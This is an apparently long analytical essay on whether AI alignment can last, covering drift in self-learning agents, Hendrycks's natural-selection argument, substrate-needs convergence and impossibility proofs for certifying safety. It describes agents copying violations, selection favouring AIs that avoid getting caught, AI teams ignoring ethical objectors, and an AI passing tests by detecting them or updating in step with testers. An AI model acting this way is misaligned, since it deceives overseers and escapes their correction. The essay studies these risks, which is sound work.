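Researchers have begun to study what happens when AI agents keep adjusting their behaviour after training. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes experiments with language-model agents that learn from the results of their own actions. In some experiments, a single agent had repeated chances to gain by departing from its trained behaviour. In others, several agents could copy one another's successful violations. Models that started out aligned moved quickly towards misaligned behaviour, violations spread through the groups, and earlier alignment training gave only limited protection.

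In the drift model's terms, this is a steady push rather than random noise, because the agents moved towards whatever was rewarded. The researchers designed the environments to reward misconduct, so the results don't show how often ordinary work rewards it. The agents also changed their behaviour without redesigning themselves. But an environment that rewards good conduct should push the other way, so developers may be able to counter the drift as long as they control the rewards.

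### How far AI builds AI

A self-improving AI could change itself faster than people could check the changes. Suppose that people in the drift model correct the AI once a month and remove a tenth of its error each time. If the AI changes once a month, its typical error settles near 0.023, as before. If it makes 100 changes of the same size each month, the error settles near 0.23.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation, and have improved computer chip circuits. Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that present models are helping to produce better training data for later ones. These are contributions to successor systems, and in none of them does an AI design its successor alone.

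Rapid progress does not show that AI is driving its own improvement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently programs use it, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, greater investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3, which makes about 11 before rounding. All three trends began about a decade ago, well before AI could do much research. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms, their yearly factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total to about 34, but growth from hardware and investment would still depend on factories and money.

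If each improvement shortened the wait for the next, growth could in theory become faster than exponential. Genewein and colleagues point out that obstacles usually slow such growth long before it runs away, but nobody knows when they would slow AI self-improvement.

AI might also speed up alignment research. At OpenAI, Leike and Sutskever planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Gillen doubts that such help would be enough, because people and AI together would still be poor at foreseeing flaws that appear only in new conditions. He sees one way it could go well. The engineers, or the AIs working for them, might realise that they can't reliably find and fix problems, and push for a pause while researchers develop AI whose beliefs and desires people can read. That would require an automated researcher to admit how little it could check, even when its developers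 hoped for good news.

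## Selection among many AI systems

An AI that improves itself produces a line of successors, and there may be many lines at once, belonging to different companies, armies and households. Some lines will spread and others will disappear. The population can then diverge from human values even if no AI changes its aims, because the AIs with worse aims may leave more copies.

### How a small advantage takes over

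The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as the web changed, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

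AI systems could easily meet the conditions for natural selection, because users adapt one model to many different jobs, developers base new models on old ones, and people copy the models that work best.

Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 AI agents follow the rule "don't break the law" and one follows "don't get caught breaking the law", a contrast that Hendrycks uses. The second rule allows a few more options, so suppose that agents following it leave 1% more copies in each generation. The ratio of the second kind to the first after *n* generations is then

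(1/999) × 1.01ⁿ

| Generation | Share of agents that avoid only getting caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 13% |
| 700 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 1,500 | 99.97% |

The agents' owners may never have compared the two rules. They only copied the agents that earned more. Seven hundred human generations take roughly 17,500 years, but 700 AI generations would take less than two years at one generation a day. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes.

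The result would reverse if inspectors found and removed just 1% of the lawbreaking agents in each generation. The agents' relative growth would then be 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and they would slowly die out. A small advantage therefore makes takeover likely only if nobody can recognise the variant and remove it as fast as it spreads.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argues roughly as follows:

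1. AI agents will vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so natural selection will act on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so selection may shape AI more than its designers' intentions do.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.
5. If those agents are also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of their future.

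He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males spare these cubs wouldn't last, even though no lion is trying to spread its genes.

The inference from lions to AI is open to doubt, because people decide which AIs to copy. When farmers bred sheepdogs, the dogs that did as the farmer wanted left the most puppies. Hendrycks agrees that being useful helps an AI to spread, but so do merely appearing useful and being hard to remove. If a company can easily switch off one AI but has built its whole operation around another, the second will probably last longer. Unlike a farmer, who can see whether a dog bites the sheep, the owner of a highly capable AI often can't check its work. Selection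 would therefore depend more on appearances as the gap between the AI's abilities and its owner's widened.

Hendrycks supports the second premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue followed rules that people could read, and developers gave up that transparency for systems that taught themselves and performed better. That is a real loss, but it is much easier to use ordinary words to tell a modern language model what not to do than it was with Deep Blue.

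He doesn't claim that the outcome is inevitable. He recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation, and he accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition. His argument therefore mainly gives reason to fear that people won't manage to keep AI aligned. It would be much weaker if a single aligned AI had no rivals.

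### Substrate-needs convergence

Philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that having no rivals wouldn't help, because selection would continue among the AI's own parts. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something runs on, which for today's AI is mostly silicon and metal. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction on the website Alignment Forum, limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems and concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it. People still mine the metals, build the chips and repair the power stations that AI needs, so the theory does not yet apply to any system.

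Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, gives the clearest version, which Ellen helped to edit:

1. No system can completely sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it can't foresee.
3. Because of these effects, some of its parts will eventually act in ways that promote growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
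5. Protecting the original goals against selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the rest.
7. The physical needs of machines are incompatible with those of biological life.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The AI will therefore eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it began with.

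Selection can favor some parts over others even if none of them has goals. If a piece of software happens to make factories order more of the hardware it runs on, there will be more of that software next year. *Lenses of Control*, another essay on the theory, presents it as an extension of the familiar idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. The theory adds that the need for them eventually overrides the goals they were supposed to serve.

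The conflict with biological life comes from chemistry. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen points out that making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C and that computers run best when very cold, while people need to stay near room temperature all their lives. He reports Landry's estimate that selection among self-sufficient machines would destroy ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons to expect this to happen fast, for example that machines could reuse existing software and build new parts in days or months, but doesn't show how Landry reached the figure.

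Petillo set out only to show that the theory is plausible, and he takes no position on whether it is true. He says some of its supporters think they can prove it.

### Whether control can keep up

Few people would dispute that even a superintelligence will sometimes fail to predict what it causes. Petillo and Ellen both accept that the argument depends on the fifth step, that no system can have enough control. When a reader asked where to find the proof, Ellen answered that a proof would mean little to people who hadn't first taken the time to understand the premises. That may be true, but it leaves readers to judge the step by informal arguments.

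Petillo compares two kinds of physical system. In a gas, the random movements of the molecules average out, so we can predict the pressure without tracking individual molecules. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail. He suggests that if the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, an AI can't predict its own effects well enough to control them.

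But people can often steer things that they can't predict. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit, where small errors grow quickly. Its operators keep it there by measuring its position and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. If an error triples between corrections and each correction removes 90% of it, the error shrinks to 30% of its former size each cycle. The operators need to correct errors before they grow too large, but they don't need to forecast the orbit for the next century.

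A commenter on Petillo's essay makes a similar point about engineers, who run very complicated systems with few failures by adding backups and staying well within safe limits. The commenter expects a superintelligence to be better at creating such protections, since intelligence creates them. One reply cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite rules and inspections that should have prevented it. The reply also raises the more troubling point that engineers usually learn more about a system as they work on it, whereas an AI that keeps learning also keeps creating new things to learn about.

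Petillo compares harmful parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but some survive and kill the patient. He leaves open whether an AI would do better because it is intelligent or worse because it is so large and complicated. Posting as WillPetillo, he also puts the problem in a formula:

*y* = *x*ᵃ − *x*ᵇ

Here *y* is the AI's effect on the world, positive if good and negative if bad, and *x* is its capability. The exponent *a* determines how fast the power of control grows with capability, and *b* determines how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If *x* is 100, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1, then *y* is 900. Swapping the exponents makes *y* −900. Substrate-needs convergence requires *b* to be larger than *a*, and nobody has measured either exponent.

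Biology offers some evidence that control can keep up with size. An elephant has many times more cells than a person, any of which could become cancerous, yet elephants don't seem to get cancer more often. They have extra copies of a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying. Their defences improved through evolution as their bodies grew, without anyone needing to understand cancer. Elephants do still get cancer, but the species survives because a tumour dies with its host. If a single machine system covered the whole planet, there would be no others left to survive a similar failure.

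Ellen has a more specific objection to error correction. A commenter on his essay proposed that an AI could keep many copies of itself, have them constantly check one another's software, and switch off any copy that had changed. Ellen accepts that this works for flipped bits but thinks it fails for higher-level errors, such as a neural network's false beliefs or an unexpected interaction between automated factories, because there is no original to compare them with. An AI that learns is supposed to change, so a checker has to identify which changes are harmful.

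He adds that checking is a form of selection. If an AI removes every harmful variant it can detect, only the ones it can't detect remain. He gives the example of toxoplasma, a microscopic parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of cats, so that a cat eats the rat and the parasite can reproduce. The rat doesn't notice, even though it is far more capable than the parasite.

Variants that escape a fixed test can spread, as bacteria resistant to an antibiotic do, and this is a serious problem for any such test. But a variant that escapes one test may still fail another, and its effects become easier to detect as it spreads. For example, software that had taken over enough factories to poison the air would be detectable from electricity bills. The variants to worry about are those whose effects can't be detected until it is too late to reverse them, and Ellen doesn't show that any system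 must produce them.

*Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a later online discussion of the theory, raises the problem that a controller can make errors too, so it needs a second controller to correct it, which needs a third, and so on without end. The discussion also describes a possible solution, which is to make the controller unchangeable by storing it redundantly and let only the systems below it adapt. This would end the regress because a controller that never changes can't drift. But the controller would also have to judge new technology with old concepts, as a restored copy of an earlier AI would.

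### Keeping a few quantities within bounds

An AI might protect people without modelling all its effects, much as a roof keeps out rain without tracking each drop. It could do this by keeping a few things within safe limits: temperature, oxygen, clean water, food, radiation and poisons.

Roman Yen's *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, responds to this suggestion by arguing that machines and biological life would need a barrier between them, which only the machines would be strong enough to maintain. People could offer nothing in return, since machines would be better at physical and intellectual work and could reproduce without them. The machines would therefore have no reason to maintain the barrier.

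That answer changes the question from whether an AI could protect people to whether it would want to. A commenter on Yen's summary objected that it only restates the ordinary alignment problem, because an AI that cared about people wouldn't need to be paid. Landry replied that alignment depends on metabolism, so agents that live on different materials and energy must diverge over time. But this reply assumes that an agent's final goals must come to match its physical needs, which is what the theory is supposed to prove.

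Ellen's answer is better. He grants that machines can measure and control temperature and pressure, but says that life also depends on countless subtler conditions. For example, nobody can list every poison that future factories might release. People added lead to petrol for decades before governments banned it. But an AI could monitor people's health directly and, if they began to fall ill, stop whatever it had recently started. This would work for harms that appear quickly and can be undone, but not for a chemical that takes forty years to act and can't be removed from the sea.

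Yen also claims that the barrier would have to be perfect forever, because machines that got through a single pinhole would multiply until they had consumed everything. A breach is only that dangerous if nobody can respond while it is small. Rats that reach an island can destroy its seabirds, but people have removed rats from whole islands. If most machines were still aligned, the defenders would be machines at least as capable as the intruders.

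Chip factories already melt silicon and handle toxic gases in towns where people live, so having different needs doesn't stop machines and people from sharing a planet. Sharing would become impossible if the machines never stopped expanding. Petillo thinks sceptics must explain why selection would ever leave part of the biosphere alone. A sceptic can answer that an aligned AI would enforce a limit on expansion, but the two sides are then arguing about the fifth step again.

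A reader of Petillo's essay suggested that an aligned AI convinced by the theory would shut itself down to protect people. Petillo thinks this might work for an AI still confined to a laboratory, which would only have to persuade its developers not to continue. Once the AI had spread around the world, he says, shutting down could make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would be the ones to survive.

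### A limit that a child can learn

One critic argued to Ellen that intelligent beings often learn to respect a limit even when it is inconvenient. The critic asked why parents can toilet-train a child but nobody could teach a civilisation of machines to stay off the Earth.

Ellen gave several reasons why machines would be different from children. Children depend on adults to survive, so evolution has made them inclined to listen, whereas self-sufficient machines wouldn't depend on people. Children who cause serious harm usually suffer for it too, and all children stop growing at adult size. In any large group of children, a few won't learn, but they do little damage. If a few machines stayed on Earth and kept multiplying, he thinks they could end human civilisation within decades.

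The critic replied that alignment research exists to give AIs by design what evolution gave children. He also noted that Hindus in India have refused for many generations to eat cows, although they could. If people can sustain such restraint, a superhuman AI might do so reliably enough that nobody would expect it to fail even over geological time. He thought Ellen had shown at most that the problem may be unsolvable in practice, which he said would be a better argument for a ban than a claim of logical impossibility.

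Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is very little time for evolution, and that people and cows need much the same environment. He said machines would have to restrain themselves at a rate of almost 100%. He also agreed that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

His point about numbers has some merit. Even if each machine were very unlikely to break the rule, at least one probably would in a large enough population. But one rule-breaker would not necessarily cause a disaster. Towns survive having thieves because everyone else locks their doors and calls the police. Similarly, the machines that keep the rule would only need to be a large enough majority to stop the others, which is far less than 100%. The exchange ended without agreement on whether that majority would last.

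### When aligned agents form a worse organisation

People can already test whether a group of AIs behaves as well as its members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running the same model.

The researchers used twelve tasks in which unethical choices could bring better business results. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client, for example on how to increase a bank's profits. These tasks came from real cases in which American regulators had punished companies. In another, a software team had to choose news articles that would attract many readers, and false articles tended to attract more. In the last, a software team had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. Other models scored the consultancy's proposals on business value and on principles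 adapted from Claude's constitution. The researchers measured the software results by counting false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more tasks, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in the consultancy's ethics scores. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

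The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent that had to produce only a financial forecast didn't think about whom the plan might harm. Agents with a broader view objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. The final proposal therefore came mostly from agents that hadn't objected. This is selection on a very small scale, since the contributions that got passed on were the ones that helped finish the job. Reviewers didn't solve the problem, because they tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

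The teams' disadvantage varied by model. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and hospital tasks but stayed the same for news. OpenAI's models showed no clear gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that an agent that behaves well alone won't necessarily behave well in a team, and that developers should test single agents and teams separately.

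The results also show how the competition Hendrycks describes might begin. In tasks like these, a company that kept whichever team earned the most would tend to keep the less ethical ones. But Shen and colleagues chose tasks where ethics and profit conflict, and many ordinary jobs reward honesty.

In these experiments, each team worked on one project, and no agent copied itself, built its own hardware or competed to survive into another generation, so the results don't show whether an aligned population would drift over centuries or millennia. The improvement in Opus 4.5 does show that developers can sometimes remove a group's failings by changing its members. Researchers could test the disputed fifth step more directly by letting simple programs copy and alter themselves under a supervising program, then measuring whether the supervisor loses control as the population grows.

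## What the impossibility proofs show

Nobody has proved the disputed step in the theory of substrate-needs convergence, that an AI can't control its side effects. Other claims about the limits of AI safety do have proofs, most of which build on a theorem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. These proofs give good reason to think that no test can correctly sort every possible AI into safe and unsafe. People often mistake this for proof that a highly capable AI can't be safe.

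### No test works for every program

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which will happen. For example, a program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Knowing whether it ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. Running the program may not settle it, because a program that hasn't stopped yet could still stop later.

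The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and its input and always says correctly whether the program will finish. Turing proved that there is no such procedure. Suppose somebody had one, called H. Somebody else could then write a program called Contrary:

1. Contrary receives the text of a program.
2. It uses H to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input.
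3. If H answers "yes", Contrary runs forever. If H answers "no", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will finish, and it finishes if H predicts that it will run forever, so H is wrong in both cases.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost everything people might want to know about programs. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover facts about how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

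Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, applied this reasoning to safety. Suppose that a test called Harm could take any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. Take any program T, isolate it so that it can't affect the outside world, and put it inside a new program called HaltHarm:

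1. Run T.
2. When T has finished, do something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T halts, so it is harmful if T halts and harmless if T doesn't. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine, if containing a machine means stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. They accept that an approximate test might work, with an error rate that people could make as small as they liked but never zero. The title of the Max Planck Society's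 press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond these conclusions.

### Particular programs

The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but that doesn't stop anyone from proving Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable.

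A program can do more than that and still be easy to check. This one operates a crane:

1. Read the weight of the next load.
2. If it is 5 tonnes or less, lift the load. Otherwise, sound the buzzer.
3. Go back to line 1.

The program will never order a lift after reading the load's weight as more than 5 tonnes, because its only lift order comes after the check on line 2. This proof takes one sentence, although the program never stops and could be given infinitely many different weights. The proof holds forever, but it covers only the program's orders. Someone could still get hurt if the scales are faulty or if they stand under the load.

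Alfonseca and colleagues know that some programs are predictable, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People can also carry out any program with a pencil and enough paper, but they have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out, and this makes their behavior fairly predictable.

This reply shows that the theorem allows for a predictable superintelligence, but not that developers are building one. Current AI agents routinely write and run new programs. CSER also grants that a complicated program may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting it.

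Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all simple machines with a given number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, the five-state case was still open because nobody had proved that about 40 machines that seemed to run forever actually did. In 2024 an online group made up largely of amateurs settled them all. The busy beaver was the machine people had suspected since 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps. So people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. But the difficulty rises steeply with size. The record for six states was already above 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and an AI is vastly more complicated than any of these machines. Developers are unlikely to prove much about an AI unless they design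 it to be easy to check.

### Uncertifiable is not misaligned

An AI may be aligned even if nobody can prove it. Like Arvan's proof, these theorems are about recognising aligned AIs, not about whether any exist or stay aligned.

Rice's theorem applies to safety only if some programs are safe. If none were, a correct test could simply reject every program. The safe programs don't have to be capable ones, so this isn't evidence that a safe superintelligence exists. The theorem also has nothing to do with time. HaltHarm's two lines never change, and whether it is harmful depends on T.

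Being unable to certify that an AI is aligned still matters, because people have to decide whether to use it. If they can't tell aligned AIs from misaligned ones, they can reject both or accept some risk. The size of the risk depends on how common misaligned AIs are among the AIs developers actually build, and theorems about all possible programs don't provide that frequency.

### Certificates that are sound, complete and fast

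A test can be possible in principle and still take too long. If a program gets no outside input and runs on a computer with finite memory, we can find out whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint by an independent researcher, describes three properties that people would want in a procedure for certifying AIs:

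- **Sound:** it never certifies a misaligned AI.
- **Complete:** it never rejects an aligned AI, and its certificates cover every possible input.
- **Fast:** the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the AI's size.

According to Agarwal, a procedure can have any two of these but not all three. The table shows what remains after giving up each one.

| Property given up | What people can still have | Example | Main limit |
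|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Exact answers for simple, precisely stated properties | Programs that reason through every case a network can be in | The time needed can grow exponentially |
| Complete | A guarantee for a limited range of inputs | Programs that calculate upper and lower bounds on a network's output | No guarantee outside that range |
| Sound | A quick verdict on any AI | Human ratings, benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour | Some misaligned AIs will pass |

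Agarwal supports this with two theorems. According to one, a procedure that is sound and complete can't be fast. For ordinary neural networks, this is because checking them is an NP-hard problem. Nobody has found a fast general method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For AIs that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete procedure at any speed. Agarwal notes that present language models have limited memory and precision, so strictly speaking only the result about speed applies to them.

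The other theorem is meant to show that a sound and fast procedure can't be complete, because it has time to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal gives the example of an AI that receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if *x* is greater than a fixed threshold θ. The AI counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned AI with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give different answers only when *x* is above 0.04 and at most 0.06, so a tester who never tries that range can't tell them apart.

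But anyone who can open the AI and read θ can settle the matter at once. Even a tester who can only ask questions could tell these two AIs apart by trying *x* = 0.05. The theorem assumes that the tester sees only the AI's answers, so it describes a real problem with testing large models from the outside but doesn't limit every possible procedure. Arvan's proof has a similar gap.

The conclusion doesn't depend on this theorem, because the first one already implies that no procedure has all three properties, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. But this rules out only a procedure that works on every network, including the hardest. NP-hard problems often have easy cases, and companies routinely solve enormous scheduling problems that are also NP-hard.

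Giving up completeness may also be a smaller loss than the table suggests. A procedure could reject every AI it couldn't analyze and still issue certificates covering all inputs for the few it could, just as our proof covered all inputs for the crane. Agarwal's theorems don't settle whether any highly capable AI would be among those few, which is the important question for long-run alignment.

An experiment in the same preprint shows how quickly a fast method of checking a network can reach its limits. Agarwal trained a tiny network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever two inputs were both between 0.5 and 1. A fast program that calculates bounds could confirm this for up to 49% of that region but failed at 64% and above. The method is fairly crude, and slower programs work well on networks of moderate size, but leading AI models are billions of times larger.

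*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also a preprint, reaches a similar result about speed with a different argument. The proof turns a logical formula, whose variables can each be true or false, into an AI that acts safely when the formula is true and dangerously when it is false. The AI is safe in every situation only if the formula is true for every combination of values. A single combination that makes the formula false proves that the AI is dangerous, but proving that it is safe may require checking every combination. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

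Yao argues that such worst cases matter more for advanced AI than for ordinary software, because a capable AI with slightly wrong aims would search for the rare situations in which its rules fail. This is a good reason to want guarantees for every input. But the theorem is about which AIs are hard to check, and developers could choose to build ones that are easier to check. The argument is more worrying if an AI designs its own successor, because an AI with something to hide could choose a design that people can't check.

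### Whether safe AIs are vanishingly rare

Yao also makes a much stronger claim, that the set of safe networks has measure zero, meaning that it takes up no volume among all the possible settings of a network's weights. A randomly chosen network would then have no chance of being safe. Yao concludes that training would almost never find a safe network.

Yao's proof doesn't work. It defines a network's safety margin as its distance from behaving unsafely, and counts the network as safe if that margin is at least some required amount. Yao shows that a small change in the weights can reduce the margin, and infers that there are unsafe networks extremely close to every safe one. But that follows only for safe networks whose margin is exactly the required amount. If the required margin is 1 and a network has a margin of 3, every network with sufficiently similar weights also has a margin above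 1, because the margin changes gradually as the weights change. Those networks fill a region of nonzero volume, so the safe set can't have measure zero if it contains even one network whose margin exceeds the requirement.

Yao's simulation doesn't support the claim either. He generated 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm. The set of safe policies is supposed to have no volume, so a random sample should contain none, although the simulation used a looser standard of safety than the theorem.

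Yao also argues from the number of possible behaviours. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 situations and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to answer "yes" or "no" in all of them. If only one of these ways is safe, the chance of picking it at random is 1 in 65,536, and the chance shrinks very fast as the number of inputs grows. But Yao simply assumes that only one is safe. If just one of the 16 situations were dangerous, and only one answer to it did harm, half of the 65,536 ways would be safe. Training also doesn't pick behaviours at random, which is why networks can learn to add.

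Yao's argument is stronger for rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in a million cases, a million independent examples have only a 63% chance of including it, so an AI that learned only from real events might never encounter one. Trainers can invent examples, however, just as airlines use simulators to teach pilots to handle engine failures. The difficulty remains for disasters that nobody has thought of.

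He calls his central argument the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behaviour, but he argues that they would need to know all the rules to choose training examples that cover them. If that were true, nobody could train a program to recognise cats, since nobody can write down a complete rule for what a cat looks like. People can recognise good examples without knowing the full rule, and networks can learn from those examples to judge new cases. Networks sometimes learn the wrong rule, which makes alignment difficult but not contradictory.

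Yao also claims that training an AI to be more capable generally makes it less safe, because capability comes from learning broad patterns and safety depends on exceptions to them. That may happen in some cases, but the general claim needs a proof, and Yao gives only a verbal sketch.

### Safety after the next change

Almost all of these results concern an AI that stays the same. In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita asks whether anyone could know in advance that an AI will still be safe after it modifies itself.

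Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its next version. A program keeps its safety status if it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether this is so, given three conditions:

1. The behaviour of the next version depends only on the behaviour of the present one, not on how somebody wrote it.
2. A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
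3. Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

The proof uses Rice's theorem. Under the first condition, keeping the same safety status is a property of what a program does. The other two conditions ensure that some programs have this property and others don't. The theorem therefore rules out a general test for it.

The first condition is hard to meet, because two AIs that behave identically today might rewrite themselves differently tomorrow. The larger problem is that, as Gumbau Mezquita infers from the theorem, even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

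His own example contradicts this. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and his Φ produces a next version that answers only the input 0, so the next version is never safe. Anyone who knows that a program is safe now therefore also knows that it is about to become unsafe. No algorithm can decide, however, whether the program was safe to begin with.

A system can also stay safe while it keeps changing. Suppose the crane program composes a new tune for its buzzer every morning. Its behaviour keeps changing forever, but the updates can't alter the line that checks the weight, so the original proof applies to every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the changes a system may make to itself can avoid the theorem, but the system then loses some ability to improve. The theorem doesn't establish how much. The crane program loses nothing, but an AI that could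 never revise the way it reasons might fall far behind one that could.

Another of his constructions applies to ordinary testing. Suppose on day *n* the testers try questions 1 to *n*, and the AI answers those safely but would answer all later ones dangerously. The next day it updates itself to answer question *n* + 1 safely too. It passes every test, but there are always questions it would answer dangerously. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't think this is likely to happen by accident, and it requires the AI's updates to keep exactly in step with the tests. An AI that could tell when people were testing it would achieve much the same result more easily.

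He also argues that people can't escape the problem by having one AI supervise another. A supervisor weaker than the AI it supervises will miss some violations, while an equally capable one brings back the endless chain of controllers that need controllers. But checking work can be much easier than doing it. A child who couldn't solve a hard sudoku can check a finished one. Developers could require an AI to supply a proof of safety with every change it wanted to make, and a simple program that never changed could check the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita considers this method too, and objects that it would block safe actions whose proofs were too long. The AI would also have to wait for each check to finish, because otherwise it would be running an unchecked version of itself. These are serious drawbacks for a company racing its competitors, but they don't make the method impossible.

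### Building from verified parts

If people can't test every AI, they could instead build only AIs that they can prove safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with a few components that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. People could build an unlimited number of systems this way, and all of them would have the property. *Scientific Reports* published a later version in 2025 under the bolder title *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

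Halting works well with this method. Each layer of a neural network finishes after a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so a stack of 100 layers also finishes. Once an AI is certain to finish, a program that Melo and colleagues call a judge can inspect its output before anyone sees it. The judge checks the input and output and returns "aligned" or "not aligned". If it returns "not aligned", the system replaces the output with a standard one that the judge accepts. Every output the system releases has therefore passed the judge's check, whatever the network inside computes.

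Loops can break the guarantee. A language model always stops because its developers limit the length of its answers, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states so that human specialists can examine each one.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting doesn't make verification easy. Each finite system can be checked in principle, but the check may take far too long, and no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. He is right about both, though a judge that examines one output at a time doesn't need to check everything in advance.

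Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and that defining the judge would be the main difficulty in practice. For the crane, the judge only has to compare a weight with 5. For an AI that gives medical advice, the judge would have to determine whether the advice is good for the patient, which depends on facts about the patient and on what she does next. If the AI is more capable than the people overseeing it, nobody can write a rule for determining that. Developers could train another neural network as the judge, but then they would need to know whether that network was aligned. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that for some models no fast filter can catch every harmful request.

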